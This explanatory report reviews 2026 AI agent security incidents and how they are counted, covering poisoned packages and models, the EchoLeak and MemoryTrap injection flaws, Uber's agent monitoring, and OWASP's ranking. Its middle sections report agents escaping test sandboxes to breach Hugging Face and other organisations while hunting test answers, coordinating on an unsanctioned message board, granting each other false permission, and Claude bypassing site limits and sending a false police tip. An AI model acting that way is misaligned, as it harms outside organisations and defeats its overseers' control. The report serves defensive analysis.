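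Accounts differ on how long the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and its founders, Dholakia and Jaff, repeat that figure in the later *Security Townhall Updates*. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. LiteLLM still tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, to check their systems. This longer window is the safer one to use.

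A bug in the malware exposed the attack, which could otherwise have run for much longer. The security company Trend Micro explains that the code started copies of itself without end and crashed the host machine. An engineer at FutureSearch traced one such crash to the litellm package, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the first report to PyPI.

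InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) counts more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version of LiteLLM. Many were probably automatic, because programs often install the newest version of their dependencies. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious release. There is less evidence of actual losses. According to a summary by the news site Claw Times, OWASP's review of early 2026 lists a breach connected with LiteLLM and the AI training-data company Mercor that affected AI laboratories, but the summary doesn't specify what they lost.

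On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that claimed to be a version of Qwen2, an open language model. The real weights would have taken about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, which lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. Ali and Case found it after three days and 108 downloads. None of Hugging Face's own scanners had caught it. The account was called LQCTestingSpace, so the upload may have been a test, though Ali and Case count it as real malware.

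Download counts are also a poor measure of how many victims there were. Another malicious model had 126 downloads when Ali and Case detected it, within an hour of its upload. Few people would find an unknown model that quickly, so automated programs probably made most of those downloads.

Holzbauer and colleagues cite reports of skills that tried to steal private data from Macs or redirect cryptocurrency, and say that marketplaces introduced automatic scanning after such reports. The skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed came from registries other than ClawHub, but they show how such attacks work. One was presented as a calculator but opened a reverse shell. Another sent emails for the user and blind-copied each one to the attacker, much like postmark-mcp. These skills did harm in a test container, which proves they were malicious but not that anyone lost data.

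Attackers were still using the same methods in June 2026, when OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) warned of an npm package with almost the same name as the official MCP server for the Postgres database. The package sent details of the computer to an outside address as soon as someone installed it.

### Mostly old attacks with new access

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM stole passwords from computers, as malicious packages have done for years, and did not tamper with a model. Computers that run agents are good targets for this kind of theft. If the accounts agent used LiteLLM, the attackers could take the password to the supplier database without having to fool the agent. The rule about confirmed bank accounts would still protect payments made through the agent, but not payments a thief made directly with stolen bank credentials.

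The malicious code in postmark-mcp would have worked just as well in an ordinary email program, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would still have leaked the same emails. The feature specific to AI is that an agent sends messages without a person watching.

Of these compromises, harmful skills come closest to being a new kind of threat. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 of them. Of these, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, which is close to ordinary malware. Only 24 tried to override those instructions, and 8 of these also ran outside code. However, about a third of the harmful elements in the skills were aimed at the agent, for example by steering its decisions or telling it to hide something from the user. And 84.2% of the harmful elements were in the instruction file, which a scanner that reads only program code wouldn't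 check.

None of these scans or cases involved poisoned weights or training data, although laboratory experiments have shown that both attacks can work. Their absence here is weak evidence that nobody has tried them. Ali and Case's tool checks what code hidden in a model's files does to the computer, so a model with a backdoor in its weights would pass.

Criminals may also have little reason to backdoor a model. The attacker has to train the backdoor, know something about the victim's tools, and then wait for someone to use the model. TeamPCP reached tens of thousands of installations in a morning with a stolen token. Backdoors would make more sense if companies got much better at protecting their packages, or if an attacker wanted to influence one company's agent quietly for a long time.

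### Signatures, provenance and lists of parts

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file. A provenance record states which source code and build process produced the file. A bill of materials lists a product's components, and an AI bill of materials also lists its models and training data. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, recommends signed updates, bills of materials and locked versions, but doesn't test them. The judgements in the table follow from how each attack worked.

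| Case | Signature | Provenance record | Bill of materials | What else would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Only if the company insisted on Postmark's own key | Only if someone noticed the wrong source | Finds installed copies afterwards | Blocking unknown recipients at the mail server |
| LiteLLM | Only if the attacker couldn't reach the key | Probably, if the installer enforced it | Finds installed copies afterwards | Locked versions |
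| Fake Qwen2 model | Only if the company insisted on Qwen's own key | Only if someone noticed the wrong source | Finds installed copies afterwards | A file format that holds only numbers |
| Malicious skills | Only against those that imitate a known brand | Little, if the author publishes the harmful source openly | Finds installed copies afterwards | A sandbox without real passwords |

Package signing does little when the attacker is the publisher. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed his package with his own key. To catch him, a company would have had to know that the real Postmark used a different key or had no npm package. On ClawHub, signing was still a proposal when *ClawHub Security Signals* appeared.

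Provenance records would have been most useful against the LiteLLM attack. The attacker uploaded the packages directly, so they didn't match the public source code. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats this mismatch as the main lesson. An installer that accepted only releases from the official build process would probably have rejected the packages. But TeamPCP had already gained access to secrets inside that process, so a more patient attacker might have used the process to publish the malware with a valid provenance record. Telnyx has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which Akamai says removes the need for long-lived credentials that an attacker can steal and use later.

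A bill of materials would have made the clean-up after these attacks faster, though it wouldn't have blocked any of them. After 24 March, a company needed to know quickly whether any of its agents contained LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, directly or through another package. LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that searched a company's automatic build logs from that day for the two versions. For a backdoored model, a bill of materials would show which agents used it but couldn't reveal the backdoor.

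Locking dependencies to fixed versions has the best record in these cases. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs, was unaffected because its dependencies were locked. The lock has to specify a file's fingerprint, not just its version label, because TeamPCP changed what Trivy's labels pointed to. Of the skills with dependencies that Pandey and colleagues examined, 99% left at least one dependency unlocked. Locking also can't protect a company that uses an MCP server hosted by someone else, who can change the code at any time.

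A company could also wait two weeks before installing new releases, unless a release fixes an urgent security problem. That would have avoided both the LiteLLM malware and the malicious postmark-mcp update. One week would have been too short for postmark-mcp, because the public warning came nine days after the malicious version. The delay works partly because other people install the release first and may discover the problem. The LiteLLM malware was noticed only because one of those people's computers crashed.

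## Attacks and failures in deployed agents

Compromised packages have reached real companies' computers, but attacks on running agents are harder to confirm. The weakest evidence is a researcher's demonstration, on a test account, that a product leaks data after reading a hostile email. Hostile text in real mail is stronger evidence, since it shows that someone is trying the attack. Finding a victim whose agent obeyed the text would be stronger still, and knowing what the victim lost would be strongest. The evidence for attacks using EchoLeak (2025) and MemoryTrap (2026), two flaws in widely used products, is of the weakest kind. Several organisations suffered confirmed intrusions by AI agents in 2026, but no outsider had hijacked those agents.

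### Flaws that researchers showed in products

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a worker's company email and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how an outside attacker could use a single email to make Copilot send them company data, without the user clicking on anything. The email's text had to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and then past a feature that removes suspicious links.

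The security firm Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025). *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. The score reflects how easy and damaging an attack would be, not how often anyone tries it. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because users have little chance to notice an attack that requires no action from them.

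Willison had already seen similar data theft in a dozen products. He blames what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The accounts agent can read private data in its supplier database and is exposed to hostile text through its mailbox. It would also have a way to send data out if the company let it reply to suppliers. It needs both the database and the mailbox to do its job, so the company's best option is to restrict where it can send messages.

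MemoryTrap affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Cisco's published test, a user asked the agent to set up a software project that contained a hostile package. The agent offered to install the project's packages, and the user agreed. The hostile package's installation script then rewrote the agent's memory files and settings. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into its system prompt, so the planted text had much the same standing as the developer's rules.

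Cisco's team first planted a harmless instruction in the agent's memory to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent followed it every time. They then planted false security advice. When a user asked where to keep a secret key, the agent recommended a shared source file and gave no warning. The planted memory applied to every project on the machine and survived restarts.

Anthropic changed Claude Code so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt. But it told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Anthropic has a point, because a script that can rewrite a user's files could probably steal the secret key directly. Poisoning the memory mainly gives the attacker more time, since the bad advice can continue after someone deletes the package.

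Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Idan Habler, one of the researchers, claims in its introduction that one poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents. That goes further than Cisco's published test, which shows the poison spreading across sessions and projects on one machine. Cisco mentions colleagues only as people an attacker might reach. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* classifies the flaw as memory and context poisoning (ASI06), but this isn't an independent judgement, because the post's author co-leads that entry and took part in the Cisco research. The attack could equally be classified under supply chain, since it started with a package.

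### Hostile text in real mail and on the web

Criminals send hostile text to AI systems. Besides the fake invoices that Sublime Security saw in October 2026, a May bulletin from Check Point Research describes phishing emails with invisible text meant to get them past AI-powered email filters. These emails still target a person rather than the AI system. Check Point also reports that Google researchers scanned the public web and found growing evidence of indirect injection attempts, some aimed at stealing data. The planted pages show what their authors wanted, but not whether any agent read them.

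According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts observed in May, which implies about 0.2% in March. On the report's download page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, Check Point describes the same figure as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections.

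Check Point counted long payloads and took their rise as a sign of more indirect injection, reasoning that hostile text in documents and web pages tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat. This is plausible, but a jailbreak that a user pastes into a chat can also be long. The report's summary doesn't give the length at which a payload counts as long, the number of prompts, or the share of detections that a person checked. A better detector, a few new customers or one busy attack campaign could also have produced much of the rise over such a short period.

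Check Point, which sells protection against these attacks, said in its press release that the rise is consistent with injection becoming "a routine attack path", a stronger claim than the count supports. The count is reasonable evidence that Check Point's systems flagged more long hostile prompts in May than in March, but it is weak evidence of how many companies' agents were attacked and no evidence of how many attacks succeeded.

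The same summary suggests that companies lose more data through their own staff. The share of prompts with a high risk of exposing sensitive data rose from 2% to 4% in a year, and was 5.91% in business services.

Check Point also cites industry reports of a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one person used two commercial AI tools to run 5,317 commands. The attacker, not the agencies, was using the AI tools, so the case has little to do with the security of a company's own agents.

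### Ten months of agents at Uber

Uber's paper *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare account of AI agents in use inside a large company. It describes a monitoring system that ran for more than ten months, eventually on over 7,200 computers. The system collected prompts, reasoning and tool calls from coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, and processed more than 10,000 sessions a day. A cheap model screened the sessions, a more capable one investigated those that looked suspicious, and analysts reviewed the resulting alerts.

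The most common real problem at Uber was employees accidentally leaking secrets. The system found hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials that had left the company's network this way. Li and colleagues describe other kinds of attack as "exceedingly rare". Their detailed example of a prompt injection, in which a malicious email creates a support ticket containing hidden instructions, re-created an attack published by Zenity that nobody had used against Uber.

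This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Check Point's figure. If 1% of prompts carried a long malicious payload, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would see about 100 a day even if each session had only one prompt. But Uber monitored its own employees' coding agents, while Check Point's figure may include systems that strangers can write to. The accounts agent, whose mailbox is open to anyone, would probably receive more hostile text than a coding agent at Uber.

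Security tests may also explain part of the difference. Uber's analysts judged 49% of alerts false and 34% true. The other 17% were correct but not malicious, mostly because Uber's own security testers had triggered them. So a third of the correct alerts didn't come from real threats. A vendor that counts detections across many customers may struggle to tell such tests from attacks.

Uber's count also depends on what its system can detect. On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built, the system detected 28 of 42 malicious tasks, including only one of the five that involved abuse of permissions. Leaked credentials are much easier to find because they follow recognisable patterns. A simple filter that Uber later added to block outgoing credentials was correct in 206 of the 212 cases it flagged. Leaks are therefore probably overrepresented in Uber's count. But a system that misses a third of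 attacks would still have detected many attacks if they had been common.

The system raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 260 harmless tasks, but almost half of its alerts at Uber were false. A test that small could miss a false-alarm rate of 1%, and even that rate would mean about 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. Li and colleagues report that many of the false alerts came from complicated but harmless sessions, such as the analysis of a large codebase.

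Most of the study's authors worked at Uber and built the system they were assessing. Their interest in presenting it well would lead them to exaggerate the number of attacks, which makes their report of very few attacks more believable.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. They were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August.

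The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They also reached an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and a few accounts on other services. They gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

An independent investigation by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over a shorter period of four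 and a half days, including two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut off access on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise the alert that led to OpenAI's discovery until 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of that response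 didn't know what the board was, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to score well on the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

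The agents also influenced one another, as experiments on multi-agent systems would predict. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover outside companies. Another agent then posted permission on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part.

An ordinary company agent is much less likely to behave like this. OpenAI had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, it found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure.

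A case in Australia is closer to office work. In *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, White reports from a press conference by the prime minister that an OpenAI agent got into a government website for Medicare statistics on 18 June while researching health data. OpenAI told the department responsible 12 weeks later, on 10 September.

### Claude on real systems

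After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking tests for similar cases. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were told to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The network was supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm running the tests had left the connection open.

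In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. Anthropic found all three incidents by reading the test records. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by the time of the report hadn't noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search brought the total to four, all in tests built by the same outside firm.

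The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then dismissed the suspicion. A newer research model eventually stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing strong conclusions from it, because each model faced a different situation.

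Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behaviour, some of it from ordinary work inside the company. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

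In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal and notified the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

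Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement of the impact. But these cases are probably more relevant to a company than the break-ins, because an office agent regularly has to deal with forms, fees and access limits. For example, an accounts agent told to clear every invoice by Friday might create a missing purchase order itself.

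### Whether a security category needs an attacker

ABC News reported a smaller case of this kind in August 2026. An AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of the behaviour risks in the Five Eyes guidance. The agency called it specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal in a way the user didn't want, but also blamed poorly enforced boundaries.

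Each of these incidents has both kinds of cause.

| Incident | What the agent did wrong | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Searched other organisations' systems for test answers | Unknown software flaws, missing monitoring and warnings that didn't stop the tests |
| Claude's break-ins | In some runs, continued after recognising a real target | An internet connection left open by mistake |
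| Claude's actions on websites | Worked around limits and sent a false police tip | Live access to the web |
| The gym assistant | Broke the booking rules and removed another customer | A booking system that accepted the changes |

These cases most obviously belong under "rogue agents" (ASI10) in OWASP's list, but the name is misleading if it suggests an agent with aims of its own. In the three break-ins, Anthropic saw no sign that Claude was pursuing any goal except the one in the test. OpenAI's agents come closer to having their own aims, since some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords for the group, although they too had started out trying to pass a test.

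"Behaviour risks" fits all four cases better because it includes agents that take harmful shortcuts. But it is so broad that it also covers prompt injection, so a company tallying its behaviour incidents would count agents hijacked by criminals together with agents that were merely overzealous.

Others would classify the incidents as failures of permissions and isolation. In July Anthropic described the three break-ins by Claude as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. If the connection had been closed, as everyone believed it was, Claude would have attacked only a simulation. This view is also useful to a company that rents its model, because it can close a connection or withdraw a permission but can't retrain the model.

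Anthropic's later work weakens that explanation. In an experiment reported in September, it edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic now called the models' actions misaligned, but considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

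The Hugging Face case is even harder to explain by weak isolation alone. OpenAI had tested its closed environment, but the agents escaped through unknown flaws. A less persistent model would probably have stopped trying. How well isolation works therefore depends partly on how the model behaves, so a company that switches to a more capable model should test its isolation again.

Categories built around an attacker still work for the organisation whose systems are breached. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved stolen credentials, software flaws and unauthorised access, and its staff could have recorded the steps with MITRE's ATT&CK or ATLAS whether a criminal or a test was behind them. The categories work less well for OpenAI, which had no adversary to describe and needed to record why its own tests had got out of control. The four-part labels that Baek and colleagues propose can cover some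 of this, such as the false permission on the message board, which crossed the boundary between agents. But the gym assistant would have no obvious boundary label, because no hostile information entered it.

The choice of category affected how the Australian government responded to the Medicare case. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious activity but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. The review also criticised OpenAI for disclosing the incident too slowly.

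The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, including one to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of such incidents. Accepting them hasn't yet created a legal duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). A company can already require its staff to report any unauthorised action by an agent, whether or not they suspect an attack.

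## Incident counts, literature reviews and surveys

Reports like these matter beyond the company that files them, because public incident counts can include only failures that someone noticed and disclosed. In August, OWASP (2026) used such counts in a ranking for the first time, in the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Practitioners who voted on the list ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked by number of recorded incidents.

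### How OWASP built its ranking

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone. For this one, the project collected 7,714 records from public databases of software vulnerabilities and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. About 14% of the records lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that this was the first time in three years that the team had enough data to influence its decisions.

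Votes count for three quarters of the result and incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the incident data can move an entry by a tier when it differs sharply from the votes, but it has too little weight to change the whole list. The table shows four entries for which comparing votes with incidents is informative.

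| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First by votes, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or independence than the job needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom by votes, near the top by incidents |

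OWASP probably applied the 75/25 split to something other than plain ranks, such as scores that reflect how far ahead each entry was. If it had averaged ranks, prompt injection, which was 11th at best by incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it was second on both measures, would have scored 2 and taken first place. In that case, prompt injection could have stayed first only if incidents had counted for less than 10%.

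The classifiers must also have used more than ten categories, or prompt injection couldn't have come 11th. Respan reports that OWASP decided against adding new categories and folded several newer risks into existing ones, including cross-modal attacks into prompt injection. If the classifiers had counted these attacks separately, their total for prompt injection would have been too low, though probably not by much, since most of the evidence for cross-modal attacks comes from laboratories.

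### What goes into an incident database

An incident record doesn't always describe an attack on a real company. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes real break-ins, published software flaws, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and findings from security tests. It also has an entry for each attack type in two testing tools, garak and promptfoo, so some of its "incidents" may never have happened. According to one announcement, the dataset had 7,725 records. OWASP's collection has 7,714, but the similar size doesn't mean the two collections are the same.

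The dataset labels each entry by type, so readers can separate real cases from research, but the total combines them. To remove duplicates, a program merges two records if they share a vulnerability number, a source number or a web address, or if they have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. This removes many repeats, but it could also lower the count by merging attacks on three companies into one incident if a single article described them all. Each merged record keeps the highest severity that any of its sources gave, which can make the collection look more serious.

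Databases of AI harms have other biases. MIT researchers use a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public and experts. MIT's *Incident Timeline* warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. The model's labels match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' labels match each other. That is a reasonable standard for a classifier, but two experts may often disagree when a report leaves out the cause.

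MIT's *Incident Overview* reports that about half of the incidents in that database are labeled as intentional. An incident database can contain many wrong answers and accidents, while a vulnerability database contains software flaws. When OWASP pools the two kinds of source, its ranking depends partly on how many records each supplies. Another thousand reports of AI harm could move misinformation up the ranking even if it had not become more common.

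### Whether good defenses explain the missing injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a defense effect: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). A rarely recorded attack could still be very dangerous to a company that stopped defending itself.

The experiments give this some support. Newer models resist most of the fixed attacks that fooled older ones, so a criminal who copies an old attack will usually fail. Limits on what an agent can do would also reduce the number of recorded incidents. If an invoice fools a company's accounts agent but a rule blocks the payment, the company loses nothing and has little reason to report it.

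However, Wilson also told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is unavoidable and that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, resistant models are unlikely to be the main reason for the low count. Limits around the model could explain it, but a small company that has just installed its first agent may not have set any. Failures at such companies should still reach the databases, even if a bank with a large security team has none to report.

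Companies have also worked for years to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high by incident count, so efforts to prevent a risk don't necessarily keep it out of incident records. The comparison with prompt injection is imperfect, because employees often leak data by accident, while someone has to write a prompt injection.

OWASP takes the small number of recorded injections as a sign that the risk is high but well defended. This explanation is hard to disprove as it stands, because thousands of recorded injections would also have been a sign of high risk. Invicti, which sells security testing, states flatly that low incident counts mean the defenses are working. That may be true, but confirming it would require some evidence of how many attacks the defenses stopped.

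### Other reasons the count could be low

Companies may suffer prompt injections without noticing or reporting them. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, required no click, and a well-made attack can leave the user with an ordinary-looking summary. A false answer is easier to spot, because the person who receives it may know it is wrong. Uneven reporting could therefore explain both prompt injection's low rank by incidents and misinformation's high rank, while the defense effect explains only the former.

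New laws may not close this gap soon. A European reporting requirement took effect on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026), writing in The Next Web, says it has a different aim.

Vulnerability databases may also miss flaws in hosted services, because they exist largely to tell customers what to patch. If a provider fixes an assistant on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and the provider may not request a public vulnerability number, though EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted service, did receive one. The weakness that Blue41 found at Bunq was in the bank's own assistant, so no other company had a copy to fix. Many prompt injection flaws are probably also specific to one company, because they come from how that company connected a model to its data.

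People can also file the same incident under different categories. Respan describes excessive agency as covering damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. A hostile invoice that triggers a payment therefore fits both excessive agency and prompt injection, and one that makes the agent email supplier records to an outsider fits sensitive information disclosure.

Incident counts can understate prompt injection when each incident gets a single label based on its result. Suppose a database records 1,000 successful injections (the numbers are invented). In 500 the agent leaked data, in 300 it took an unauthorised action, and in 200 it only gave a strange answer. Only the last 200 would be labelled as prompt injection. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* avoids this by allowing several OWASP labels for one incident.

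Finally, attacks may simply be rare. At Uber, accidental credential leaks were common and attacks on coding agents very rare, which matches OWASP's incident data fairly well. Coding agents are less exposed to strangers than an accounts mailbox. Still, good defenses alone don't easily explain Uber's experience, because a monitor that reads prompts should also have caught some failed attempts.

Filing incidents by result is probably the largest of these effects. It follows from how OWASP defines its categories and doesn't assume many unseen attacks. It is also plausible that attackers make few attempts, at least against agents that strangers can't write to. The defense effect probably explains part of the gap too, but there is less reason to think it is the main cause.

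### Data that could settle the question

These explanations make different predictions, so better records could separate them.

| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defenses | Attempted, blocked and successful attacks at companies with different defenses | Similar numbers of attempts, but far more successes where defenses are weak |
| Under-reporting | An independent audit of a random sample of agents' logs | Successful injections that the companies hadn't noticed or reported |
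| Missing hosted services | Providers' private lists of the flaws they have fixed | A larger share of injection flaws than in public databases |
| Filing by result | The same records with separate labels for cause and result | Many injections among the leaks and unauthorised actions |
| Few attacks | Counts of hostile text reaching agents that strangers can write to | Few attempts even where defenses are weak |

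Testing whether incidents are filed by result would be easiest, because OWASP already has the records. Two people could independently label the cause and result of each incident in a random sample of 400. If the records describe the cause, that sample would be large enough to estimate the share caused by injection to within about 5 percentage points.

For each incident, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* records some of the information that the other tests need: how someone made the agent act, what the agent could reach, whether a safeguard existed, and whether it held. It separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations and sets aside anything Enkrypt AI's staff can't verify. The company sells AI security, so outsiders should check these choices. An incident registry also can't show how many attacks failed unnoticed or how many agents were never attacked.

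Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from the overlap between two lists. Suppose one database has 200 prompt injections, another has 150, and 30 appear in both. The first database contains a fifth of the second one's cases. If the two collect cases independently, the first should also contain about a fifth of all cases, so the total is about 1,000. But incident databases copy from one another, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also can't count attacks that no one could have noticed.

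### The gap for misinformation

According to OWASP, wrong answers lead to wrong actions more often than the voters assumed. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge misinformation by how companies used language models in the past, although an agent can now act on a wrong answer. In its example, a coding assistant reports a security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An accounts agent could misread an invoice for €8,400 as €84,000 and request that amount. The rule about confirmed accounts would allow the payment because the account is genuine, but a check against the purchase order would stop it.

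The incident data is a reason to take such errors seriously, but it doesn't measure how often agents make them. Some of the records may concern chatbots that only gave someone false information. Security professionals who ranked misinformation low in the vote may agree that it is common but consider it a job for whoever tests the product's accuracy.

### Counting what researchers have tested

A literature review counts studies, so its results depend on which studies it includes. For their September 2026 review, Baek and colleagues searched scholarly databases for work from 2022 onwards and followed references from related papers. They included 66 studies in their survey of threats. To examine the experimental evidence, they then selected 22 that tested an attack on an actual agent, described the attack in enough detail, and published at least one item such as code, attack prompts or data.

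These 22 studies favour single agents and pay less attention to attacks that persist over long periods, exploit the relationship between a person and an agent, or spread through complicated multi-agent systems. Few of the defense tests use adaptive attacks, which is a weakness in the selected evidence because many defenses did badly when researchers redesigned their attacks.

Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten of these are connected to studies among the 22, so treating them all as 33 separate pieces of evidence would count much of the same work twice. Topic counts can also mislead. A study that tests memory poisoning on one agent and false messages on a group gets labels for both memory and multi-agent systems, even though it never tested memory poisoning on a group.

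The entry rules also explain some of the gaps. The review leaves out training-data poisoning unless the study has something specific to agents. The experiment that used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes models output gibberish would probably not qualify, although a company building an agent on an open model would want to know about it. A company's private test of its newest model would not qualify for the group of 22 unless the company published some of its materials.

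Baek and colleagues warn that their findings describe only the selected studies and don't show that research is missing elsewhere. The field also changes quickly, and one of the best tests of adaptive attacks so far, Google DeepMind's experiment with 16 cooperating attackers, came out two months after the review.

Prompt injection features prominently in both practitioners' votes and published experiments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, because security professionals read about the experiments and researchers choose problems that security professionals worry about. Single agents with simulated email are also relatively easy to test. A two-agent payment system isn't necessarily safe just because fewer people have attacked one like it.

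### Asking companies and their staff

OWASP's vote is itself a survey, and its voters chose to take part in a security project, so they aren't a random sample of companies that use AI. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote measures what practitioners are worried about. A single ranking doesn't show whether they worry about an attack because it happens often, because it would be very expensive, or because nobody knows how to stop it.

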